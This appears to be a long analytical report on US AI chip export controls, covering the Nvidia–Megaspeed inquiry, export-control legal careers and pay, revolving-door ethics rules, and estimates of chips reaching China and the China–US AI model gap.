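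Nvidia has confirmed that its lawyer contacted Commerce, so that much is well established. The agents' refusal to meet and Kessler's reply are a little less certain, since they come from an official whom the *Times* did not name and who had reason to protect the department. The reason for the transfer is the least certain, because it comes from unnamed people, some of whom may not have made the decision themselves. The CBS report does not necessarily confirm it, as the same former officials could have spoken to both news organizations.

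No public account describes what an OCC-IS attorney did. The agents refused the meeting. An attorney may have told them to, or nobody may have asked for legal advice until the Justice Department stepped in. The episode is fair evidence that career investigators could resist pressure for a while, but very little evidence of whether Commerce lawyers could.

Teter, a company lawyer, could telephone the head of BIS, while agents reportedly had to route their own contact with Nvidia through the same official. A staff attorney would have struggled to get the same access. Neither Teter nor Kessler has disclosed in detail what they said to each other, so it is unclear whether Teter used his access to slow the inquiry or only to get information.

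Moving the case gave it some protection from Kessler but left it exposed to political pressure, because the Attorney General also serves at the president's pleasure and the president has publicly defended Jensen Huang. Career prosecutors can refuse to sign a filing or resign, but they cannot make the department bring a case. A lawyer who joins the National Security Division to work on chips would have more power over charges than an OCC-IS attorney, but would still need approval from political appointees in the largest cases.

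The inquiry probably had its greatest effect on computing power before any of this. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month after BIS agents asked for its records and two months before Teter's emails. The August contact therefore did not prolong Nvidia's direct sales, though delay could still have helped Megaspeed buy through other sellers or move chips it already had. YAC News cites trade records showing that Megaspeed bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment with Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026. That period extends eight months past the "no sell" decision, but the total does not show whether any purchases came after it.

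## What job notices, career histories and client advice show about law firms, pay and entry

Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS himself during the Megaspeed inquiry, but many companies approach the bureau through a law firm. That work is confidential and official records contain little about it, so the public evidence is mainly client alerts, lawyers' biographies and job notices. Firms and employers write these to attract clients and recruits, so they are fairly reliable about duties and pay but much less reliable about what any one lawyer achieved.

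### Work for clients

Much of the work starts with classification. A chip designer's lawyer collects the datasheet, the die area and the engineers' performance figures, calculates the TPP at each bit length, and writes an opinion on whether the chip falls under 3A090. If the answer is unclear, the lawyer can ask BIS for an official classification. *Chris Chamberlain*, Morrison Foerster's profile of a partner who used to work at BIS, lists such requests among his tasks. An official answer protects the client better than a private opinion, but a company whose chip is just under a limit may prefer not to ask.

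For a license application, the lawyer describes the item, the parties and the end use, and gathers evidence that the chips will stay where the buyer says they will. The January 2026 policy on sales to China added to this work by requiring nine certifications with each application. Firms also advise companies that receive an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells one company that it needs a license for a particular product or customer. Applied Materials received such a letter about SMIC in 2020.

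In an internal investigation, outside lawyers preserve emails, interview staff, reconstruct the shipments and work out which ones needed a license. Then they advise the company on whether to disclose any violations. Companies often hire a firm for this because their own lawyers may have approved the sales.

Data center contracts have become part of export control practice. A lawyer drafting a lease of computing power can require the customer to state where its ultimate parent is headquartered, report any change, and accept audits. The contract also has to settle who bears the loss if BIS refuses a license after the operator has bought the servers. Lawyers who had not expected their work to involve the EAR now negotiate these clauses for landlords and lenders.

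Private firms seem to have plenty of people for this work. Morrison Foerster counts more than 50 lawyers in its national security practice, though they also handle sanctions, CFIUS and other matters. *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), an article on the January 2026 rule by Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues at Covington & Burling, has 13 authors. If lawyers who understand chip rules are scarce, the shortage is probably worse in government than in large Washington firms.

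### A client's response to the November rule

The November 2026 rule put an end-use control on chips for data centers that rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster published its client alert on November 19, the day the rule took effect. Some clients needed an answer immediately because the rule gave only a conditional 30-day grace period to shipments already on their way.

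The firm told data center operators, cloud providers, chip designers and foundries to reassess their customer checks, compliance procedures, supply chains and contracts. It advised operators with several sites to work out whether BIS might count the sites together, and whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Clients could raise objections with BIS directly or through a trade association, which companies that depend on BIS for licenses may well prefer.

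Suppose an operator has three linked data centers in Norway, and Chinese companies rent 1,000 H100s across them. Those chips total about 15.8 million TPP, so new chips for any site need a license. If the operator moves the Chinese customers to one site and stops sharing workloads between it and the others, only new chips for that site need a license. If it cuts the links between all three and leaves about 333 of the rented H100s at each, every site supplies about 5.3 million TPP, and new chips for any of them don't need a license under this control.

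Moving the customers to one site is the sort of separation the alert describes. Splitting them into three small groups relies on the same definition of linked data centers, but BIS might treat a split made to avoid the threshold as a red flag, and a careful lawyer would warn the client of that. The Chinese companies keep their 1,000 H100s either way, but after a three-way split they could no longer use them as one machine. That matters a good deal for training a large model and much less for running one. How far the rule reaches here depends on how the operator wires its sites, and the operator will probably follow its lawyers' advice on the wiring.

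Lawyers can also advise clients to do more than a rule requires. A lawyer who tells a client to refuse every customer with Chinese shareholders goes well beyond the headquarters test, and the refused customer has no license denial to appeal. Courts rarely interpret the EAR, so a law firm's reading is often the only one a company has when it signs a contract.

This is decent evidence that private lawyers affect who gets compute, but weaker evidence that any one lawyer does, because Wiley and other firms published their own analyses and a client who dislikes one firm's interpretation can pay for another.

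Law firms advise clients on how to influence BIS as well as how to obey it. In *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, Timura and Toussaint (2026), who practice at the law firm Gibson Dunn, told exporters that the departure of longtime officials had created an opening. They argued that new policymakers with less institutional memory might accept fresh approaches, and that exporters might win previously unavailable licenses by linking chip sales to the administration's goal of spreading American AI technology abroad. They also expected BIS to publish rules that were less technically complex. That forecast did badly for chips, since the November rule runs to 132 pages. Their advice on licenses shows how a lawyer might change the result of an application without any change in the law.

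### Pay

In its 2026 notice, the Department of Commerce offered OCC-IS attorneys $85,447 to $197,200 a year, at grades GS-11 to GS-15 of the federal pay scale. The jobs are in Washington, with some telework, and require a Top Secret clearance. An attorney can rise to GS-15, but the department does not guarantee it. Applications closed on July 6.

Large law firms pay far more. The market rate for associates (salaried lawyers below partner) reached $235,000 for first-year lawyers and $455,000 for senior ones in November 2026, according to Henderson's *BigLaw boosts bonuses, pay for associates creating new market rate* (2026). A first-year associate on that scale earns $37,800 more than the top of the OCC-IS range. At the New York firm Cravath, year-end and special bonuses add $26,000 to $155,000. Not every firm with an export practice pays on this scale, and those that do expect very long hours.

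Companies' advertised salaries vary widely:

| Post | Base pay | Date of notice |
|---|---|---|
| OCC-IS attorney | $85,447–$197,200 | March 2026 |
| Associate at a large law firm | $235,000–$455,000 | November 2026 |
| Amazon, junior export controls lawyer for its cloud business | $131,500–$178,000 | Undated |
| Amazon, global trade counsel for its cloud business | $153,900–$208,200 | August 2026 |
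| Applied Materials, senior trade compliance counsel | $177,000–$243,500 | August 2026 |
| Nvidia, export compliance counsel | $176,000–$270,250 | Undated, expired |
| OpenAI, senior sanctions and trade counsel | $297,000–$330,000 | Undated |
| Anthropic, trade compliance counsel | $320,000–$385,000 | Undated |

The Amazon figures come from Amazon's *Associate Corporate Counsel, International Trade* and *Corporate Counsel* (2026). The maximum base salary for the more senior post is only $11,000 above the top of the OCC-IS range. But company salaries understate the difference in total pay because many employers add bonuses and stock. OpenAI's *Senior Counsel, Sanctions and Trade Compliance*, for example, offers equity on top of the salary.

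Applied Materials' *Senior Counsel, Trade Compliance* (2026) requires at least six to eight years of experience. Associates of that seniority earn $410,000 to $455,000 on the scale that the New York firm Milbank announced in June, according to Above the Law's *2026 Salary Announcement* (2026). The chip-equipment company's maximum pay for the post is a little over half of that. Lawyers who leave a large firm for such a job usually do so for the hours, the stock or the work.

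The pay range in Nvidia's *Export Compliance Counsel* notice is probably out of date. In 2026 Nvidia advertised a compliance post in employment law at $232,000 to $368,000. Among the companies in the table, the AI developers pay the most but want the most experience. OpenAI asks for at least ten years, and Anthropic's *Trade Compliance Counsel* notice asks for at least ten to twelve years.

Law firms set associate salaries by the year a lawyer graduated, so a second-year associate who works on the 3A090 chip controls earns the same salary as one who reviews bank loans. Any premium for scarce chip-control expertise would have to appear in bonuses, faster promotion or partners' profits, which firms seldom publish by specialty.

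### Six careers

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, joined the law firm WilmerHale in 2011 and left to spend two years at the Commerce Department during the first Trump administration. He returned in 2021 and was a partner when the Senate confirmed him as under secretary in 2025 (WilmerHale, 2025). After returning, he focused on a field close to export control, trade remedies (duties on unfairly priced or subsidized imports), along with China and World Trade Organization disputes (WilmerHale, 2021).

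Peter Lichtenbaum was the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export administration and a partner at the law firm Steptoe and Johnson. He then moved to the defense company BAE Systems to run regulatory compliance and international policy, according to Aviation Week's *BAE Systems Inc*. He has since written Covington's article on the January 2026 chip rule with twelve co-authors.

Aaron Amundson's first degree was in international affairs and French. He earned a law degree in 2004 and worked in government for nearly 20 years, eventually directing the BIS division that handles information technology. He now advises Latham & Watkins clients on AI, data centers and advanced chips, including the kinds of classifications and licenses he dealt with at BIS.

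Kevin Kurland spent 28 years at BIS and held its two most senior career posts. He has degrees in international relations and regional studies, and CSIS's *Kevin Kurland* lists no law degree. In January 2026 he joined the advisory company Beacon Global Strategies (2026), which announced a new export control practice the same day.

Chris Chamberlain audited programs at the Department of Homeland Security before law school, then clerked for a military appeals judge and worked in private practice. At BIS he was the senior policy lead on controls for chipmaking equipment. He joined Morrison Foerster in 2025, and Morrison Foerster (2026) announced his move to Singapore in September.

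Jason Lebowitz clerked for a federal trial judge and held legal posts at the FBI, the Justice Department and Commerce, most recently as senior counsel in OCC-IS. There he drafted charging letters, negotiated settlements and worked on enforcement cases involving chip manufacturing. He moved to private practice in May 2026, when Morrison Foerster (2026) hired him. His practice is broad, even with his background in chip cases. Morrison Foerster's *Jason Lebowitz* lists six client alerts since he joined, on drones, telecommunications equipment, tariffs, customs, Chinese military companies and BIS's rule on the United Arab Emirates.

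Lebowitz is the only one of the six whose listed posts include OCC-IS. The others influenced export controls as political appointees, licensing managers or policy advisers. A lawyer who wants to write chip policy should therefore look at jobs inside BIS itself, where a law degree helps but lawyers compete with candidates from other backgrounds.

Six careers are a poor sample, though, because employers announce the hires they are proud of. A BIS lawyer who spent 20 years on routine cases, failed to get a clearance or left for an unrelated job would not appear in a press release. Calculating the odds of a partnership requires knowing how many people have left OCC-IS and BIS, not just how many became partners.

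The descriptions can also inflate a person's role. An announcement reposted by Kinney Recruiting calls Steven Emme, a former BIS chief of staff who joined the law firm Akin, "a key architect" of many BIS actions, including its work on chips and AI. Chamberlain's profile credits him with "a pivotal role" in key semiconductor rules. Both descriptions may be true, but dozens of people could probably make similar claims about the same rules, and outsiders can't check those claims against the drafts.

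### What former officials may not do

Federal criminal law mainly restricts former officials from contacting the government on behalf of others. If an official worked personally and substantially on a matter involving specific parties, such as a license application or a penalty case, they can never try to influence the government on a client's behalf in that matter. For two years after leaving office, the ban also covers matters of this kind that were pending under the official's responsibility during their last year, even if they never worked on them.

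For one year, senior officials face a broader ban on contacting their former department for a client about any official business. During that year, they also may not represent or advise a foreign government that wants to influence US officials. The ban depends on basic pay, and a staff attorney on the GS scale normally earns less than the threshold.

The lifetime ban does not normally apply to regulations, because a regulation affects everyone in an industry and has no specific parties. A staff attorney who drafted a threshold for BIS in June could in principle help a chip company criticize that threshold in July. The statute also mostly restricts contact with officials. Alan Estevez, who headed BIS until January 2025, had by September co-written a Covington client note, *U.S. Commerce Department Eases Export Control Restrictions for Syria* (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, 2025). The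 one-year ban still prevented him from lobbying the department for clients, but it allowed him to advise them.

Legal ethics rules in most states also bar a lawyer who worked on a case for the government from taking it up for a private client, even behind the scenes, unless the agency consents. Other lawyers at the former official's new firm can usually take the case if the firm shuts the former official out of the work and the fees from it. If an OCC-IS attorney negotiated a penalty with a chip-equipment company and then joined the company's law firm, the firm would have to shut the attorney out in this way from the first day.

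Officials negotiating for a job outside government must stay out of matters that affect that employer. Lawyers who enter government generally have to avoid matters involving their old firm or recent clients for a year, unless an ethics official makes an exception.

### Whether the movement does harm

The best argument for letting lawyers move between government and private practice is that it helps the government recruit. Government jobs pay much less than large firms, and many lawyers would refuse them if they couldn't enter private practice afterward. Chamberlain knew how companies classify products and apply for licenses before he helped write rules for them. Former officials can also help companies obey the law. At Bosch, one person who understood the foreign direct product rule and had some authority could have prevented four years of illegal sales.

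The government loses lawyers when it most needs them. Morrison Foerster (2025) noted that Chamberlain was the second lawyer it had hired from Commerce that year. It then hired Lebowitz and, according to Morrison Foerster (2026), a Treasury lawyer who had been co-lead counsel for CFIUS. The firm thus hired at least four lawyers from two departments in less than two years. OCC-IS might need years to train a replacement for an attorney who has handled chip cases, while the companies BIS investigates can hire the attorney who left.

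Critics also worry about officials' conduct before they leave. Someone who hopes to join a firm has a reason to avoid annoying its clients. Complicated rules increase the demand for people who can explain them, so officials who draft them may profit later from the complexity. But enforcement lawyers also attract firms by winning difficult cases, which gives them a reason to pursue those cases. Hiring announcements can't show how these incentives affect officials' conduct. Finding out would require comparing the penalties negotiated by attorneys who later joined defense firms with those negotiated by attorneys who stayed.

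The clearest problem is unequal access. Beacon advertises advisers who can help companies "inform policy decisions before they happen". Small importers and most groups that want stricter controls can't afford such advisers. The legal restrictions do little to fix this because they expire or allow advice behind the scenes.

The movement probably improves compliance but weakens BIS. The harm depends on whether the bureau can replace the people it loses, and recent departures of senior licensing staff suggest that it has struggled to do so.

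### Ways in

An American law student normally needs a three-year law degree and admission to a state bar. Courses in administrative law, international trade and national security law are useful, but the student also needs enough technical knowledge to calculate a chip's total processing performance (TPP) from a datasheet and understand how data centers link their servers. 80,000 Hours says people who can explain technical subjects to policymakers are valuable even with fairly modest credentials, such as a bachelor's degree in computer science.

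Under an older OCC-IS notice, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Attorney-Advisor*, new graduates could start at GS-11 as law clerks on a 14-month appointment and become attorneys after passing the bar exam. The 2026 notice keeps GS-11 as its lowest grade but does not mention the clerkship, so students would need to ask whether the office still offers it.

In the older notice, OCC-IS required US citizenship and asked for a Secret clearance, one level below what it wants now. It also told dual citizens to be ready to give up their other nationality. Federal guidelines that took effect in 2017 no longer treat dual citizenship as disqualifying in itself, so that notice alone is not a reason for a dual citizen to rule the job out. A background investigation can take many months. Current use of illegal drugs, including marijuana in states that allow it, generally disqualifies an applicant.

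A junior associate can learn classification and customer checks at a law firm, then move to government or a company. Under the older notice, one year of professional experience was enough for GS-12. An associate who graduated in 2023 earns $270,000 on Milbank's scale and would take a pay cut of at least $72,800 a year by joining OCC-IS. The cut would probably be much larger, because the top of the government range goes to senior attorneys. Amazon's junior cloud post is another option, also with lower base pay.

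Law firms and companies can hire lawyers who are not US citizens, and most of the work needs no security clearance. But the EAR treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A firm may therefore need a license before a Chinese or Indian citizen on its staff can read some chip designs.

Mid-career lawyers have the widest choice if they already know the EAR. In their job notices, the AI developers ask for long experience with sanctions or export controls, and Anthropic also wants people who have dealt with agencies such as BIS. Applied Materials strongly prefers in-house experience in the semiconductor industry and would like its senior counsel to speak Mandarin. A litigator with no trade background could instead aim for enforcement work in government, as Lebowitz's years at the FBI and the Justice Department suggest.

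Lawyers also compete with engineers and trade specialists. OpenAI accepts a degree in engineering, computer science, physics, trade, law or policy for its *Senior Manager, Export Controls* job. In a 2024 notice for a trade compliance director, Nvidia offered $288,000 to $437,000 and listed a law degree as an advantage, not a requirement. It also valued membership in one of the technical committees through which industry advises the government. A lawyer applying for such a job would need to understand chips at least as well as the rules.

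### Work outside the United States

Foreign citizens can't normally join OCC-IS, but several other governments have chip controls. The Netherlands licenses exports of ASML's more advanced machines, and Japan has controlled 23 types of chipmaking equipment since 2023. In 2025 Taiwan began requiring approval for exports of strategic goods to Huawei and SMIC, and Malaysia began requiring permits for exports and transshipments of advanced American AI chips. Each system needs officials to decide applications and lawyers to advise companies. A Dutch lawyer working on ASML's licenses could plausibly affect the supply of chips more than most American lawyers do, since no other company makes the most advanced lithography machines.

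US rules also create jobs abroad because they apply to many foreign-made goods. A Taiwanese server maker or a German sensor company needs local staff who recognize a US licensing problem, as Bosch learned. Applied Materials (2026) advertised for a trade compliance analyst in Tokyo. Amazon's *Senior Corporate Counsel, Global Trade* describes a post that covers shipping AI chips across the Asia-Pacific region under several legal systems. Chamberlain's move to Singapore suggests that Morrison Foerster expects more of this work, which makes sense given the new US license requirements in the region.

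A foreign lawyer who wants to work in the United States can often qualify in New York after a one-year master's degree in law, though that may not satisfy every employer. Anthropic, for example, will sponsor visas but asks for a JD, the standard American law degree, as well as bar membership. Lawyers who stay in their own country usually advise on local law and work with American colleagues on the EAR.

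### What career advisers recommend

80,000 Hours recommends government work on AI policy to people who are well suited to it. Its *AI policy in the US government* notes that the US government has authority over the leading American AI companies and key parts of the chip supply chain, and names BIS as a relevant agency. It argues that carrying out a policy is often harder than thinking of one, and that even fairly junior people can matter because decision makers often defer to experts.

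The same guide warns of long hours, low job security and high turnover. Many jobs go only to supporters of the party in power. It also rates the risk of doing harm higher than in most other governance careers, partly because a bad government policy is much harder to reverse than a bad think tank report. Anyone who believes chip controls raise the risk of conflict with China would take the warning about harm especially seriously.

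The guide's most practical advice is to avoid starting in a low-level civil service job, because promotion is usually slow. The six careers partly support this. Kurland spent 28 years at BIS and Amundson nearly 20 in government, while Chamberlain entered BIS as a senior adviser after private practice. The advice fits OCC-IS less well, because a junior attorney there can work on penalty cases and advise agents long before reaching a senior grade, and law firms value that experience. The guide mentions law degrees as useful but is not specifically about lawyers.

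The guide's evidence is thin, as the organization partly admits by calling it the product of a "medium-depth investigation". In an earlier article, *Working in US AI policy* (2019), 80,000 Hours reports that most of the mid-level and senior officials it spoke to could name a large positive effect of their own work, but it could not vet their stories. People who feel they achieved little may also be less willing to talk to a careers adviser.

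Some of those officials said they had rarely made remarkably good things happen and had more often prevented harmful mistakes. The same is plausibly true of lawyers. For example, an attorney who noticed the Diffusion Rule's licensing gap in May 2025 could have spared BIS a year of confusion.

The 2019 article also estimates officials' influence by dividing the federal discretionary budget by the number of people in charge of it. The result is $142 million a year for each of 12,000 senior officials, though the article describes this as closer to an upper bound. The figures are also inconsistent, because they imply a budget of $1.7 trillion, while the article gives $1.2 trillion, which would come to $100 million per official.

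The method does not work at all for BIS. Its 2026 budget of $235 million, divided by the 585 positions it had in fiscal 2024, comes to about $400,000 per position, well below the article's average of $700,000 for all federal employees. Yet BIS decides whether companies may sell billions of dollars' worth of chips, and it spends almost nothing to block a sale.

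## What measurements show about the effect of controls on the spread of frontier AI

A lawyer who stops a chip shipment achieves little if the buyer finds the same chips elsewhere or builds equally good models with fewer chips. Researchers have tried to estimate how many restricted chips reach China, how many chips China makes, and how far its AI models trail the best American ones. Most count compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing a chip's peak 8-bit computing speed by that of Nvidia's H100, so a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e.

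### Chips diverted to China

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the AI data research organization Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate of the compute smuggled into China. Its central estimate through 2025 is 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute, or roughly what the American developer xAI had at the time.

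Epoch AI's researchers counted about 282,000 H100 equivalents in smuggling cases alleged in indictments and press reports. They reduced this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling. They assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, partly because detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are similar. Their median estimate was about 530,000.

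The researchers also estimated the size of the gray market inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal. They multiplied the likely number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might handle in a year (204 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own supply. This gave about 700,000 chips. They ran many simulations of both methods and averaged the results.

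The detection rate is the weakest input. Epoch AI's main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, while a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent. At a rate of 10 percent, the first method's total would be two and a half times as large as at 25 percent. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged chips, and neither case has been tested at trial. Averaging the two methods produces a narrower range than either gives alone, which is justified only if their errors are unrelated. Both methods use some of the same press reports, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

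Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The ChinaTalk newsletter's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses that figure and adds 312,000 H100 equivalents for 2025. Epoch AI also took much of its gray-market model from CNAS. A single indictment can change these estimates considerably, as ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 before prosecutors announced the Supermicro case.

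In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents at about $17,700 each, the price implied by Epoch AI's figures for the Supermicro case. Part of the difference could be innocent, because countries sometimes record re-exported goods differently. But the figures cover only the route through Malaysia, so they would miss chips smuggled through other countries.

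The newest figure is higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is more than a million H100s, if each H100 and its share of the data center's other equipment draw 1.4 kilowatts. The total in H100 equivalents could be larger still, because newer chips do more computing per watt. But some of these chips may have arrived in 2026, after the period that Epoch AI studied.

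### China's share of the world's compute

Smuggled chips are only one part of China's supply. ChinaTalk also estimated the other parts:

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Chip companies' sales |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Simulation built on known cases |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports and shipment estimates |
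| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Known data centers, plus an allowance for unknown ones |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

A colleague working separately estimated the compute China would need to train and run its models and reached nearly the same total. ChinaTalk still claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

China's 2.8 million H100e, including rented chips, are 14 percent of a world total of about 20 million. Without the rented chips, the share falls to 9 percent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a similar figure. It estimates from customs records and domestic production that about 10 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to China and 72 percent to the United States. Official statistics do not establish China's share. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

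Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI compute, and ChinaTalk's figures put the share slightly above half. For a lawyer, the split between the two sources matters more than the total. Better enforcement could reduce smuggling, but remote access was mostly legal until BIS's remote-access rule took effect in November 2026, so its share reflects what the rules allowed more than any failure to enforce them.

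The delay in sending data over long distances seems unlikely to stop Chinese developers from training large models on rented chips, although ChinaTalk gives it as a reason to doubt that they can. During training, chips exchange most of their data inside the data center, so the engineers' distance from them matters little. China's own restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

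Chinese policy also limits the supply of chips. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 computes at the same rate as an H100, so the stockpile is nearly as large as Epoch AI's estimate of all the compute smuggled through 2025. An American lawyer who negotiated the licenses for those chips would so far have had little effect on what Chinese developers can use.

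### What China can make

Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be just under 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power, and no more than 6 percent even at the extremes of the estimate.

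The researchers based this estimate on the supply of memory chips. The best AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Huawei has to use slower memory in about 750,000 of its chips. Another 430,000 use HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the United States restricted sales or that smugglers brought in during 2025. Only 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM, and the remaining 80,000 use newly smuggled memory. The stockpile should run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output in 2028 would be equivalent to about a million Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

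The more optimistic estimate in AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* is that Chinese companies could make enough memory in 2026 for about 600,000 chips comparable to the H100. This assumes eight memory stacks per chip and a 70 percent yield. The article gives the supply as 7 million memory "dies", but the arithmetic works only if these are finished stacks, which contain several dies each. Even 600,000 chips would be under 3 percent of Nvidia's output.

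Rated performance probably overstates what Huawei's chips can do in practice. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, and according to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers helping, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth. By that measure, its output using domestic HBM would be 3.2 percent of Nvidia's in 2028.

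### How far behind the models are

Comparisons of Chinese and American models usually rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download, because most leading Chinese developers release their weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best open-weight model's score on a general index of AI capability and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights a month earlier.

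The gap depends on what researchers measure. On another general index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, as the best open-weight model. An earlier comparison of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably the better guide to how models handle new problems.

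Developers on both sides also have unreleased models. If American companies hold theirs back for longer, comparing public models understates their lead.

### Why the gap is weak evidence either way

A three-month gap looks like a failure of export controls, given how unequal the chip supply is. By Epoch AI's count, about seven times as much compute has gone to the United States as to China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that new AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, sevenfold growth takes a little over two years, so China would be about two years behind if models depended only on national compute.

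But the gap compares only each side's best published model. A country with a tenth of the chips can produce a strong model by putting them into a few large training runs, yet still be unable to serve as many users, test as many ideas, or run as many AI agents at once. Controls could reduce all three without changing a benchmark score.

Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model on a more capable model's answers. This takes much less computing power than developing the same abilities independently, and chip controls don't directly prevent it. The lag also appears small partly because the Chinese models on the market in 2026 were trained in part on chips that Chinese companies bought or rented legally.

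No one knows how large the gap between American and Chinese developers would have been without controls. Chinese developers might have been level or ahead. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a newsletter article on an earlier Moonshot model, credits the company's progress to good work on data, algorithms and other known methods. Moonshot made that progress with limited compute and might have done better with more.

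A gap of two years would not show that controls had worked, because Chinese developers have other disadvantages. Epoch AI calculates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have less to spend on chips and staff with or without controls. American developers have also made distillation harder, and Beijing has held back imports. Amazon faces no US export controls at home, yet Raschka found its open-weight model, Ergo, 177 days behind the best closed models, almost twice as far behind as Moonshot's model.

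Another problem with measuring the lag in days is that when progress speeds up, the leading models can pull further ahead in ability while the lag stays the same.

### What Moonshot expects to lose

A better test is to see what happens when a developer's access to chips changes. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

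A released model does not improve, so Moonshot's lag behind the best closed models grows by a day each day until its next release, as long as those models keep advancing. If every new Moonshot model came out 64 days behind, the company's average lag would be about 155 days with releases every six months and about 247 days with yearly releases. By this rough calculation, losing the overseas chips would add about three months to the lag if it slowed releases from every six months to once a year, and more if Moonshot also had to train weaker models.

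This is a company's expectation, passed on by unnamed people, not a measurement. Moonshot could be exaggerating the damage to win sympathy in Beijing, or playing it down for investors. The rule also allows BIS to license some access, so Moonshot may not lose all of it.

If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much chip controls contributed. The Business Times reported that Z.AI had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective. The new chip rule could delay the model further, into 2027. Z.AI also released a much smaller model that it says matches models three or four times its size. Government lawyers and the engineers who block distillation could both reasonably claim some credit if Chinese models do fall behind.

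There are early signs that the rule is changing who uses the chips. The Business Times reports that data centers in Asia have begun approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, and that the hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7 percent between the end of October and late November. Losing Chinese customers would lower the price, but the drop could have other causes.

### Whether leaks defeat the controls

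Supporters of tight controls base their case on how much compute China can get. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written after President Trump decided to allow H200 sales to China, argues that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the United States should therefore keep its controls. Compute determines how many models a country can train and how widely it can use them, and China can't make up the shortfall with domestic production this decade. On this view, controls work if they leave Chinese developers with much less compute than they would otherwise have bought, even if some chips still get through. McGuire worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, so he is partly defending a policy he helped run.

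Export controls have less effect if Chinese developers can replace the computing power they lose, and ChinaTalk's figures allow a crude estimate of how much they have replaced. The estimate assumes that without controls, Chinese companies would have legally bought a fifth of the world's 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e), or 4 million. They actually bought 460,000, so the controls removed about 3.5 million. Smuggling and foreign rentals replaced about 1.5 million of that, or 42 percent. Counting all of China's own chips as replacements raises the share to 67 percent, but that assumes none of them would have existed without the controls, which is unlikely.

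Those percentages depend heavily on the assumed share of the world's compute that Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. If that share is only a tenth, smuggling and rentals alone replaced almost all of the compute the controls removed. A fifth is plausible, since Nvidia said in 2023 that China and other restricted markets had supplied 20 to 25 percent of its data-center revenue, but nobody can observe the true figure.

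Supporters reply that replacement chips are worse and cost more. Epoch AI notes that resellers of smuggled chips may charge 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and Nvidia doesn't service them. Supporters can also point out that leaks are a reason to write and enforce better rules. If the November rule ended foreign rentals and nothing took their place, the 42 percent would fall to about 13 percent. That drop is an upper limit on the rule's effect, because developers who lose rented chips will have more reason to smuggle.

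### Whether controls build up Chinese rivals

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* disputes this. People who share his concern fear that the sales Nvidia loses will fund a Chinese competitor strong enough to make the controls useless.

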